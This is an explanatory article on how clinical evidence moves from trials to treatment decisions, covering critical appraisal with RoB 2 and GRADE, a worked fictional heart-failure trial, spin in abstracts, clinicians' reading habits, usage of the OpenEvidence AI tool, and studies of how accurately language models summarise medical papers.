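# Human Critical Appraisal and AI Summaries of Clinical Evidence in Medical Decisions

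## From published studies to a treatment decision

Evidence-based medicine is the practice of choosing tests and treatments based on research in patients, together with the clinician's judgment and the patient's wishes. The term first appeared in print in 1991, in a journal of the American College of Physicians (ACP), according to a joint press release from ACP and OpenEvidence (2026). Since the practice began, researchers have published far more studies than any clinician could read, so the work is divided. Some people run studies, others collect and judge them, committees turn those judgments into advice, and clinicians mostly read the advice. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let clinicians bypass much of this process. A clinician types a question and within seconds gets an answer a few paragraphs long, often with references.

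### The steps from trial to bedside

Take a man of 78 with heart failure and poorly functioning kidneys, who has been in hospital twice this year. A new tablet, added to his usual drugs, might keep him at home. Should he take it? (The case is fictional, numbers included.)

The evidence begins with a primary study, which reports original research on patients, such as a randomized trial, rather than reviewing other studies. Suppose investigators randomly assigned 4,000 patients to the tablet or a placebo and followed them for two years. In the placebo group 20% went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 16% in the tablet group. This difference can be described as 4 percentage points, one patient spared an admission for every 25 who take the tablet, or a 20% cut in relative risk. All three descriptions are correct, but the last makes the benefit sound largest. The full report also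 gives two facts that matter a good deal to this man. The average participant was 66, and the investigators excluded anyone with severe kidney disease. The abstract, a summary of a few hundred words at the head of the paper, may omit both facts.

Critical appraisal is the structured judgment of whether a study's result is believable, how large it is and whether it applies to the patient at hand. Believability depends largely on the risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study's design, conduct or reporting have distorted its result. If many patients on the tablet dropped out with dizziness and the investigators analyzed only those who stayed, the 16% may make the drug look better than it is. An appraiser also looks for spin, which is reporting that makes a result look more favorable than the data warrant. A typical example is an abstract that barely mentions a failed main outcome and dwells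 on one subgroup that did well. It is uncertain whether this trial's result applies to a 78-year-old with bad kidneys.

A single trial can overstate a treatment's benefit by chance. In a systematic review, reviewers find, appraise and combine all eligible studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. They might find four more trials of the tablet, two of them disappointing, and calculate a pooled benefit of 3 points instead of 4. The pooled figure is a better guide than the first trial alone, but it is less detailed. Each trial is reduced to a row in a table, and readers can't see the effects of differences in dose, background treatment and who could enroll unless the reviewers analyze them separately.

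The reviewers then have to decide how far to trust their figure. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be in an estimated effect across all the studies. The usual method for rating it is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The World Health Organization uses it, and so does Cochrane, a nonprofit that produces independent reviews, as TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* notes. There are four ratings:

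- High: the true effect very probably lies close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is probably substantially different.

Under GRADE, evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without assigning the treatment, usually starts at low. Raters lower the rating for risk of bias, disagreement between studies, patients or outcomes unlike those in the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished. They can also raise it, chiefly for a very large effect. A rating applies to one outcome across the studies, not to a single paper, so the same review can report high certainty about hospital admissions and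 low certainty about kidney damage. The company OpenEvidence, whose software answers clinicians' questions, now grades each published paper in an answer from A to D. It built the feature on GRADE, but a paper's grade does not tell the reader how certain the effect on a given outcome is.

Next, a guideline panel uses the review to make a value judgment that no trial contains, which is whether a 3-point reduction in admissions is worth the dizziness, the cost and one more tablet a day. Its recommendation may be a single sentence, labelled strong or conditional, with a certainty rating. The kidney exclusion appears only in a remark further down, if at all. The panel's search for studies also has an end date, so the recommendation doesn't reflect later trials until the next update.

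Many clinicians never open the guideline either. They use a reference work such as UpToDate, where experts summarize clinical topics. These experts combine guidelines, reviews, recent trials and personal experience into a paragraph of advice, and a hurried reader cannot easily tell which of these a given sentence is based on. The clinician must then ask again whether the result applies to the man of 78, and the information needed to answer that is in the methods section of the first trial.

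This condensing usually preserves the direction of the effect, while detail about who took part and how certain the findings are tends to be lost. But each step also contributes work that few clinicians could do alone between appointments, and a one-sentence guideline recommendation may well be a sounder basis for treatment than a quick reading of one trial.

### Three AI products

An AI summary is a shortened account of one or more studies, written by a large language model. Products of this kind differ a good deal in their inputs and in how a reader could catch a mistake.

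In the simplest case, a clinician gives an AI one paper and asks for the main findings. The summary serves the same purpose as the abstract, and anyone who doubts it can check the full paper. A common worry is overgeneralization, where the summary makes a broader claim than the paper does. For example, a summary might say "The tablet keeps patients with heart failure out of hospital" when the trial had no patients with severe kidney disease.

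An AI answer tool retrieves medical literature in response to a clinical question and writes a cited answer. OpenEvidence is the dominant one in the United States. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool*, an analysis of internet searches up to June 2025, found that it accounted for 98.7% of searches across the leading tools of this kind. The core product is free for doctors. The company relies on advertising, from which it expects to earn $400 million to $500 million this year, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). In March, the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York announced that they would build the tool into their electronic patient records, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

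The papers cited in such an answer come from every step of the route just described. OpenEvidence licenses 13 journals from the JAMA Network, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. It also has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane and, since November 2026, with the ACP for its clinical guidance. One paragraph can therefore cite a single trial, a systematic review and a guideline, each with a reference of the same size. The reader can do a source check, which means opening the cited study and confirming that it supports the statement, but this will not reveal a relevant trial that the software failed to retrieve.

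In an automated review, software does the searching, selecting and combining that a review team would do. The nearest thing in everyday clinical use may be OpenEvidence's DeepConsult, launched in July 2025. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, an unofficial report, describes it as cross-referencing hundreds of studies in parallel, using roughly a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary question. In a systematic review, the team also fixes its question and its rules for including studies beforehand, runs a search that others can repeat, and gives a reason for each full report it rejects. A product that skips these steps produces a long answer with citations rather than a systematic review, however many studies it covers.

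### How much clinicians use such tools

Until recently, the only figures on this came from surveys and the companies. In a March survey by the American Medical Association, 39% of physicians who use AI said they use it to get summaries of research or standards of care, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Then, on October 15, 2026, Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published a *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's query logs.

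Researchers examined about 271 million queries from 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the platform's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that over the same period, the average active user went from 18 queries a month to 39.5, and the share who came back the following month rose from about 70% to 90%. Curiosity probably doesn't explain a return rate that high. Clinicians with under ten years in practice asked more (43.4 queries a month) than those with twenty years or more (29.9).

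The researchers used a large language model to sort queries by purpose and topic, so any errors it made affect the percentages. The sample for this analysis held 38.8 million queries, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, with treatment and management at 33.1% and diagnosis at 13.9%. TechTarget describes the 51.9% as a share of physicians, but Harvard Medical School's release, *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, describes it as a share of queries. The release comes from the lead researchers' own institution, and only its reading fits the two smaller figures.

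Physicians also often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% among oncologists and hematologists to 88% among emergency physicians, with surgeons at about 70%. The 88% probably reflects how the questions were sorted as much as how the doctors behaved, since emergency physicians routinely treat diseases that belong to other specialties. A surgeon asking about a diabetes drug is a clearer case of going outside one's field. In *OpenEvidence*, a commentary on the study, the Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking and judgment, because users are least equipped to check these answers. The worry is reasonable, but good answers are also most useful on these questions, because clinicians know least about them without help.

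Federal money, not OpenEvidence, paid for the study, but the company supplied the de-identified data and employs three of the authors. *JAMA* is also tied to the company through the licensing agreement. These ties give little reason to doubt a count of queries, though they would matter more if the study had claimed that the answers were good. It measured use of one product in one country, and did not test whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Azra Bihorac adds in the essay *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) that researchers on clinical AI rarely measure how often clinicians check answers against sources. According to Jeannot, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned in an editorial published with the study that giving a reference for an answer does not guarantee that the software has interpreted the source correctly or that it applies to the patient.

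OpenEvidence's own figures are higher. The company claims that 65% of US physicians use it, but Exame points out that nobody independent has measured this. Mint, relaying NBC News, gives the same share, a total of roughly 650,000 US physicians, and almost 27 million "clinical encounters" in April 2026. Patel and colleagues found 556,200 physicians over the whole thirty months to the end of June. The "encounters" look very much like queries, since 703,265 users at 39.5 queries each come to about 27.8 million for June, and one patient can easily prompt several queries. In a March 2026 press release, OpenEvidence (2026) claimed that the majority of practicing US physicians use it daily, which is hard to reconcile with the study. Arab48 gives monthly averages of 37.1 queries for physicians and 44.5 for the other clinicians. If both describe June, about 475,000 of that month's users were physicians.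 That is less than half of the roughly one million US physicians implied by the company's 65%, and it counts monthly rather than daily use.

### Compared with what

An AI summary will usually miss something that a clinician would catch by reading the trial in full, such as the dropouts or the kidney exclusion in the methods. But hardly anybody reads this way for an ordinary decision, and those who do vary in how well they do it. Most clinicians rely on abstracts and on sources that other people have appraised for them, and did so long before chatbots.

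For a given decision, then, will a clinician who relies on an AI summary or a cited answer make a worse choice than they would have made using whatever they would otherwise have read? For which decisions is the difference likely to be large enough to justify the time it takes to read the primary study?

What physicians would otherwise have read depends on the question. In the *JAMA* study, physicians working in their own specialty mostly looked for evidence (literature and guidelines), and oncologists and hematologists were the most likely to ask about a particular trial. For them, the alternative is the paper, or at least its abstract. Outside their specialty, physicians mostly wanted information about a disease or a drug, for which the alternative is an UpToDate page, a colleague, or nothing.

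Each of these alternatives has faults that an AI product could in principle repair. Investigators write the abstract of their own trial and have good reason to present it favorably. A model with the full text can answer a question about patients with kidney disease, whom the abstract may not mention. A guideline may be two years behind the literature, and a retrieval tool may find a trial published last month. But a guideline has the advantage of coming from a named panel with declared interests and a published method, and when it is wrong, critics can point to the error in a text that every reader shares. Each AI answer is generated for one reader, and usually nobody else sees it before the clinician acts on it.

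Clinicians also differ in how they use the same answer. "I usually click through to the referenced papers," the emergency physician Kassel Galaty told NBC News. Readers like her use the tool to reach the primary study faster, while a colleague who reads only the answer uses it in place of the study. A log that records only the question would look the same for both.

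## Reading a trial in full: the steps and how well people do them

A clinician who opens a trial cited in an AI answer gets about ten pages, with the facts that matter for one patient scattered across them. Teachers of critical appraisal recommend a fairly standard order: frame the question, judge the risk of bias, read the main result, weigh the harms, and decide whether the trial applies to the patient. An abstract is enough for only some of these steps.

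### The steps in order

The reader first writes down the question in four parts, abbreviated to PICO: patient, intervention, comparison and outcome. For the 78-year-old man, the patient is an old man with heart failure and bad kidneys, the intervention is the new tablet, the comparison is his usual drugs alone, and the outcome is another hospital admission. If the investigators compared two doses of the tablet, or measured a blood marker instead of admissions, the reader can see at once that the trial answers a different question. An abstract usually has enough detail for a rough version of this step, but a phrase such as "adults with heart failure" may leave out an age limit of 75.

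The next step is to judge the risk of bias. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) is the standard tool for randomized trials, a revision of one that Cochrane introduced in 2008. The rater judges a single numerical result, such as the relative risk of admission at one year, rather than the whole trial, because investigators may count deaths reliably but measure pain badly in the same patients. The rater answers up to 22 "signaling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed judgment (low risk, some concerns or high risk) for each of five domains, which the rater can override with a stated reason. The overall judgment is generally as bad as the worst domain, and "some concerns" in several domains can add up to high risk.

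| Domain | What the reader asks | Where to look | Will the abstract do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Was the order of assignment random? Could staff foresee the next assignment? Do the groups differ at the start by more than chance would explain? | Methods, table of baseline characteristics, protocol | No. "Randomized" covers good and bad methods |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Did patients or staff know who was getting what, and did this change their care? Did the investigators analyze patients in the groups they assigned them to? | Methods, flow diagram, statistical analysis plan | Only for blinding, if the authors mention it |
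| Missing outcome data | For how many patients is the outcome unknown? Could the reason be connected to the outcome? | Flow diagram, footnotes to the results tables, appendix | No |
| Measurement of the outcome | Was the method suitable and the same in both groups? Could knowing the treatment have influenced the assessor? | Methods, protocol | Sometimes, for an outcome such as death |
| Selection of the reported result | Did the investigators choose this measure or analysis from several after seeing the results? | Registry record and analysis plan, with their dates, compared with the paper | No. Even the paper is not enough |

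If investigators analyze only the patients who kept taking the tablet, this counts under RoB 2 as a deviation from the intended treatment, not as missing data. People who stay on a drug often differ in health from those who stop, so the analysis no longer compares two random groups. Sterne and colleagues point out that a patient deciding about treatment may want to know the effect of actually taking it, but the usual analyses of that effect can be seriously biased. The figure that includes everyone the investigators randomized, in their original groups, is safer.

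The tool's criteria are less strict than many readers expect. An unblinded trial can still be at low risk of bias if knowing the treatment didn't affect the patients' care or the measurement of outcomes. Missing details don't always count against a trial either. If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and a journal with strict word limits published it, the rater can assume that the allocation sequence was probably random. The tool also leaves out who funded the trial, on the grounds that any influence should show up in the five domains. It doesn't cover outcomes that the investigators measured but never reported. A reader can look for these by comparing the outcomes listed in the trial registry with those in the paper.

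The main result is the one for the primary outcome, which the investigators chose in advance as the test of the treatment. The reader needs the number of events in each group and a confidence interval for the difference, both of which a well-written abstract contains.

Trial papers usually report harms in a table of adverse events and in the flow diagram, which may give patients' reasons for stopping treatment. Abstracts often reduce this information to a phrase such as "well tolerated". Rare harms may not appear even in the full paper. If none of 1,000 patients on a drug has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

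To judge whether the result applies to a patient, the reader compares the patient with the eligibility criteria and the baseline table, then estimates the patient's own risk. The risk matters because the same relative reduction prevents more admissions among patients who are admitted often. An abstract rarely has enough detail for this step.

### A worked example

Suppose one of the disappointing trials of the tablet enrolled 2,000 patients with heart failure (this trial is invented too). Investigators gave 1,000 the tablet and 1,000 a placebo for a year, and the primary outcome was at least one admission for heart failure. The abstract's results and conclusion run as follows:

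> In patients under 65, the tablet reduced heart failure admissions by 40% (P = 0.04). The reduction across all patients was 20%. Treatment was generally well tolerated. The tablet is a promising option for patients with heart failure.

The results table in the full paper gives 100 patients with an admission on placebo and 80 on the tablet. From these a reader can work out the rest:

- Risk on placebo: 100/1,000 = 10%. Risk on the tablet: 80/1,000 = 8%.
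- Relative risk: 8/10 = 0.80, which is the 20% reduction in the abstract.
- Absolute reduction: 10 − 8 = 2 percentage points.
- Number needed to treat: 1/0.02 = 50 patients for a year to spare one of them an admission.

The next step is to calculate the 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/1,000), or about 0.0128 (1.28 percentage points). Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.5 points either side of the estimate, so the interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points. At the upper end, the tablet prevents one admission for every 22 patients who take it. At the lower end, it causes one extra admission for every 200. The P value is about 0.12. A trial of 2,000 patients was too small to tell whether the tablet works, so this result doesn't show that it fails.

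The 40% reduction in the abstract comes from the 800 patients under 65, among whom 40 of 400 on placebo and 24 of 400 on the tablet were admitted to hospital. Among older patients the figures hardly differed, at 60 of 600 on placebo and 56 of 600 on the tablet. This is weak evidence that the tablet works in younger people, because a test of whether the two age groups respond differently gives a P value of about 0.19, so chance could easily explain the gap.

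The registry record makes the subgroup result look even weaker. The investigators had planned subgroup analyses by sex and diabetes status, but not by age, and the appendix shows ten subgroups. If a drug had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. A rater could still judge the result in all patients to be at low risk of bias from selective reporting, because the investigators analyzed it as planned, but the under-65 result would be at high risk.

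The flow diagram also shows that the investigators lost track of 60 patients on the tablet and 20 on placebo. They counted all 80 as having had no hospital admission. If a quarter of the missing patients in each group were admitted, the totals rise to 95 admissions on the tablet and 105 on placebo, and the reduction shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.

Dizziness led 70 patients to stop the tablet and 30 to stop the placebo, a difference of 4 percentage points, or one extra patient for every 25 treated. For every admission the tablet may have prevented, about two extra patients stopped taking it because of dizziness.

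The man of 78 could not have joined this trial, because the investigators excluded everyone over 75 and anyone with severe kidney disease. A reader might still try to apply its result to him. He has already been admitted twice, so his risk is much higher than 10% a year. If it were 40% and the relative risk of 0.80 held for him, the tablet would cut it by 8 percentage points, a worthwhile benefit. But the interval around the relative risk runs from 0.60 to 1.06, so the tablet could do anything from lowering his risk by 16 points to raising it by 2, before allowing for his kidneys. This trial alone gives him little reason to start the tablet, and the pooled result of all five trials would be a better guide.

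### Whether experts see through spin

The invented abstract is an example of spin. In the SPIIN trial, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects experienced readers, who should be hard to mislead. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read the abstract of a cancer trial with a statistically nonsignificant primary outcome, half in a version with spin and half in one without. The clinicians were corresponding authors on trial reports, trial investigators and reviewers of French national grants, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

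Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment's likelihood of benefiting patients at 3.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.9 for the others. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of research on the subject, reports a 95% interval of 0.07 to 1.35 for this difference of 0.71. The effect is therefore small and may be close to zero, and both groups were skeptical on the whole. Readers of the spun version also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 compared with 5.1). They seem to have noticed that something was wrong without lowering their ratings of the benefit accordingly. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the study's importance or of whether another trial would be worthwhile.

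They were also more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3), which could correct the false impression if they read it. Participants read only the abstract, and the trial measured their opinions, not what they prescribed. Among 35 reports, the review found only one other that was relevant to how spin affects readers. That report compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the US drug regulator's reviews of the same trials, so it doesn't show whether any doctor prescribed differently.

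Spin is common. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and found spin in 48% of the abstracts' conclusions. Eleven percent focused on a favorable subgroup, as the invented abstract does. In cancer, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 35% of trials, usually optimistic wording such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging". Researchers have begun to study whether language models can detect such wording, for instance in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026).

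The cardiovascular study also found spin in 54% of the conclusions in the main text, slightly more than in the abstracts. A clinician who opens the full paper but reads only the conclusion is therefore no better protected from spin than one who reads only the abstract. Reading in full helps because it includes the methods, the results tables and the registry record, where authors have less room for interpretation.

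### How far clinicians read

Most doctors don't get to the later pages of an article. Baethge and Franklin, in *Primary Care Physician Readership Practices of the Printed Versions of Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, used 57 surveys from 2000 to 2019 in which German general practitioners and internists marked the pages they had read in an issue of the journal. On average, 38.7% had read the first page of a full-length article and 12.3% the second. The figure barely fell after that, so about one in eight read the whole article. These doctors were browsing the journal with no particular patient in mind, and a doctor with a question to answer may read further.

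*In an Age of Open Access to Research Policies* (Moorhead, Holzmeyer and colleagues, 2015) came closer to that situation, and logged what people opened instead of asking them. The researchers gave 336 US physicians free access to about 9,000 journals through Stanford's library, along with UpToDate. Over 11 months of full access, 34% opened at least one research article, 43% used the service without opening any, and the rest never came back after registering. Those who did open articles averaged 1.2 a week and looked at 3.6 abstracts for each one. The physicians had volunteered for a study of research access, so they were probably more interested in research than average. But some had access elsewhere that the log would miss, and opening an article doesn't mean reading its methods.

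Some of these physicians said they didn't use the service because they lacked time; cost was not the obstacle. The surveys collected in *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us* suggest that clinicians spend roughly three to four hours a week on journals. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters applied the tool to 70 trials and took 28 minutes on average to assess a single outcome. The average OpenEvidence user asks 39.5 questions a month. Appraising one result for each at that rate would take more than 18 hours, longer than clinicians spend on journals in a month according to those surveys. However, few of those questions depend on a single trial, and a clinician can skip most of the paperwork that reviewers have to complete.

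Reviewers' own assessments can take much longer. Crocker, Lam and colleagues timed their work on a review of services that help older people stay independent (*Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane’s revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, 2023). Each reviewer needed 127 minutes per study, and the two then met for another 54 minutes to settle their differences, for a total of almost six hours of staff time per study. That covered seven or eight results on average, or about 17 minutes per result for one reviewer before the meeting. Trials of complicated services are harder to rate than trials of a tablet, so these figures are probably near the top of the range.

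### Whether trained raters agree

Two trained people who do all this work on the same trial often reach different judgments. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Minozzi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24) for the overall RoB 2 judgment, among raters with substantial experience of systematic reviews. Agreement was best on randomization (0.45), lower on missing data (0.22), and almost absent on deviations from the intended treatment when raters were judging the effect of assignment (0.04).

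The original Cochrane tool did no better in one comparison. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the ratings in 17 Cochrane reviews of physical therapy with those of outside reviewers who had not seen the original ratings. Across 109 trials, the kappa for the overall judgment was 0.02.

Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when most ratings fall into one category. If two raters each call 90% of results high risk, they will agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Ratings do sometimes cluster like this, as when Crocker and colleagues judged 72% of their results to be at high risk, 28% to raise some concerns and none to be at low risk. But clustering can't explain all of the low agreement, because raters can read the same facts the same way and still give different answers.

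Trial reports seldom include much information on whether patients or staff departed from the plan because they knew which treatment was being given, and reviewers have handled this gap in two defensible ways. Crocker and colleagues thought it always possible that disappointed patients in the comparison group had sought help elsewhere, so for most studies they answered "no information", which meant a rating of at least "some concerns". D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, found the same gap in trials of remote therapy for alcohol and drug use. They answered "probably no" unless they saw a specific problem, which allowed a rating of low risk.

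Crocker and colleagues had similar trouble with missing data. The guidance includes a question about whether data were available for "nearly all" participants, and they had to decide what that meant. For yes-or-no outcomes, they allowed one missing patient for every 20 recorded events. The invented trial had 180 patients with an admission, so this rule would allow nine missing patients. It would fail because it had 80, even though they made up only 4% of its patients.

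Written rules of this kind help. In a later study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues spent about 40 hours on practice ratings and on writing instructions specific to their review. After that, agreement was only 0.11 on the first five studies but reached 0.42 on the next 11, and the time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. This much preparation is practical for a team reviewing dozens of similar trials, but not for a clinician with one patient.

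Many teams skip it or misuse the tool. D'Souza and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, 81.7% of which wrongly rated whole trials instead of particular results. A published rating is therefore a considered opinion that another careful team might not share, which also matters when researchers use such ratings to evaluate an AI tool. Low agreement is less worrying for the obvious, serious faults that a clinician most needs to catch. In the invented trial, anyone who opened the flow diagram would see that 80 patients were missing, whatever rating they then chose.

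### What teaching achieves

One remedy is to teach clinicians to appraise better. Cochrane's *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings* looked for controlled studies of such teaching for qualified health professionals and found three, with 272 participants in total. In two of the three, teaching led to statistically significant gains in knowledge. According to a summary by the Effective Health Care Alliance (2004), knowledge in one early trial rose by 25% among those who took the course and 6% among those who did not. None of the three studies measured whether participants treated patients differently or whether the patients did better, and the reviewers had some doubts about bias in the studies. Their search ended in 2011, so there may be newer trials it did not include.

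Results for students are similar. *Effectiveness of teaching evidence-based medicine to undergraduate medical students* found that some courses can improve knowledge, attitudes and skills, but no evidence that these gains carried over into clinical practice. Teaching on the ward, using current patients, may do more than a classroom course, and some studies of it also report changes in behavior. For appraisal courses in general, though, the demonstrated benefit is higher test scores. Few studies have tested whether these courses change treatment.

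## Checking an AI summary of one paper

A clinician without time to read a trial can ask a chatbot to summarize the paper's main findings. The summary is easier to check than an answer drawn from dozens of papers, because everything it should contain is in one document. Researchers have now checked several thousand such summaries, with seemingly conflicting results. Physicians rated AI summaries highly for accuracy, and in one comparison two raters preferred them to summaries by experts. Other researchers found that most models make broader claims than the study's authors did, and that spin affects models more than it affects clinicians.

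### High marks for accuracy

In an early test, published in 2024, ChatGPT-3.5 condensed 140 abstracts from 14 medical journals to less than a third of their length. Two of seven physicians scored each summary against its abstract. On scales from 0 to 100, the median score was 92.5 for accuracy and 90 for quality. The physicians found that 4 of the 140 summaries had serious errors, meaning ones that would change a major interpretation of the study. One summary described an open-label trial as double-blind, and another left female sex out of a list of risk factors.

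Four in 140 is about 3%, with an exact 95% interval of 1% to 7%. At that rate, someone who read ten summaries a week would encounter a serious error every three or four weeks. The researchers recommended using the summaries to decide which papers deserve a closer look, but said life-critical decisions should still rest on a full reading of the paper, alongside guidelines.

A newer model did better still in a comparison with experts. *Large Language Model versus Clinician Written Summaries of Research Papers* (Guthmann, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 POEMs (Patient-Oriented Evidence that Matters) with summaries of the same studies that Microsoft Copilot, running a GPT-4o-class model, wrote in the same style. POEMs are short expert summaries that *American Family Physician* prints for family doctors. Two trained raters scored each summary on 13 items. The AI summaries averaged 12.1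 points and the expert ones 10.6, a difference of 1.5 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0), at similar lengths. The raters also mildly preferred the AI summaries.

The experts lost points mostly for leaving out background and the study's limitations. A writer who fills in every heading scores well on a checklist, and models do this reliably. The website LLM-DOCS, which shares its name with Guthmann and colleagues' label for their AI summaries, includes Background and Limitations among its fixed headings. An editor with a 350-word limit may drop the background on purpose. Leaving out the limitations is harder to justify, and the AI summaries were probably more useful in this respect.

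The raters found errors in 2 of the 24 AI summaries and 9 of the 24 expert ones. With samples this small, the true error rates are uncertain. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 27% for the AI summaries and 19% to 59% for the expert ones. If the two sets are treated as independent, the P value for the difference is about 0.04, so the AI's true error rate is probably lower. A clinician who distrusts the AI summary and turns to an expert one may therefore not be reading a more accurate text.

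### Broader claims than the paper's

A summary can get every number right and still overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They classified the wording of each conclusion and counted three kinds of broadening:

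- A generic claim applies a result to a whole category of people or things, with no number or other limit on the group. Investigators had reported that either of two once-weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar more than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks have gone.
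- A change from past to present tense turns what happened in one sample into something that holds in general. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- Action-guiding claims turn a finding into advice. The authors of a diet study concluded that their results supported the Mediterranean diet for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". The step is small here, because the authors had gone most of the way themselves.

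Of 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals, 20 already contained at least one such claim. The table shows how many AI summaries of those abstracts contained one.

| Model | Asked for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
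| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

The choice of model makes a large difference. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is thin support for the newest version they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced almost the same number of broad summaries as ChatGPT-4.5. Of the two, they counted only ChatGPT-4.5 as overgeneralizing, because its P value was 0.047 and Claude's was 0.064. Neither value meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis.

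They also suggest trying older models, since several newer ones did worse. But an older model could introduce different errors, as ChatGPT-3.5 is the model that described an open-label trial as double-blind.

The most surprising result is in the table's second column, where the instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. They tried only one wording, and the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the opposite direction. Even so, a clinician can't assume that asking for accuracy will produce it. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, though many chat windows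 don't let users change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 full clinical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). News reports tend to turn a figure like this into "five times as likely", which overstates the difference when the outcome is common. For example, if 20% of expert summaries contained a broad claim, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of AI summaries did, which is slightly less than three times as many.

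Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a broad claim isn't always unwarranted. They checked summaries against the original text and did not judge whether the evidence could support a broader claim. Any doctor who prescribes a drug because of a trial has already moved from "reduced" to "reduces", and if five large trials agreed about the tablet, the present tense would be right. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what you think a summary is for. That is fair for a reader who only wants to know whether a paper is worth opening. But someone treating a 78-year-old man with bad kidneys needs to know the limits on who took part, and can't tell from the summary that they are missing.

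Models may also broaden claims because they evaluate them less skeptically than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how people and models interpret such statements and found that models gave scientific conclusions higher ratings than laypeople or scientists did. The researchers allow that a model's wider information could sometimes justify the higher ratings, but a summary of one paper should reflect only that paper.

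### Sensitivity to spin

A model may also carry over exaggeration from the paper. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models the 30 pairs of abstracts from the SPIIN trial. The models answered the same questions the clinicians had, including the 0-to-10 rating of the treatment's likely benefit.

Spin raised the clinicians' ratings of benefit by 0.71 points and the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points. All 22 models shifted more than the clinicians did. For a trial of an addition to colposcopy (an examination of the cervix), GPT-4o Mini rated the likely benefit at 7 from the spun abstract and 3 from the neutral one. Specialized medical models were no less affected by spin as a group.

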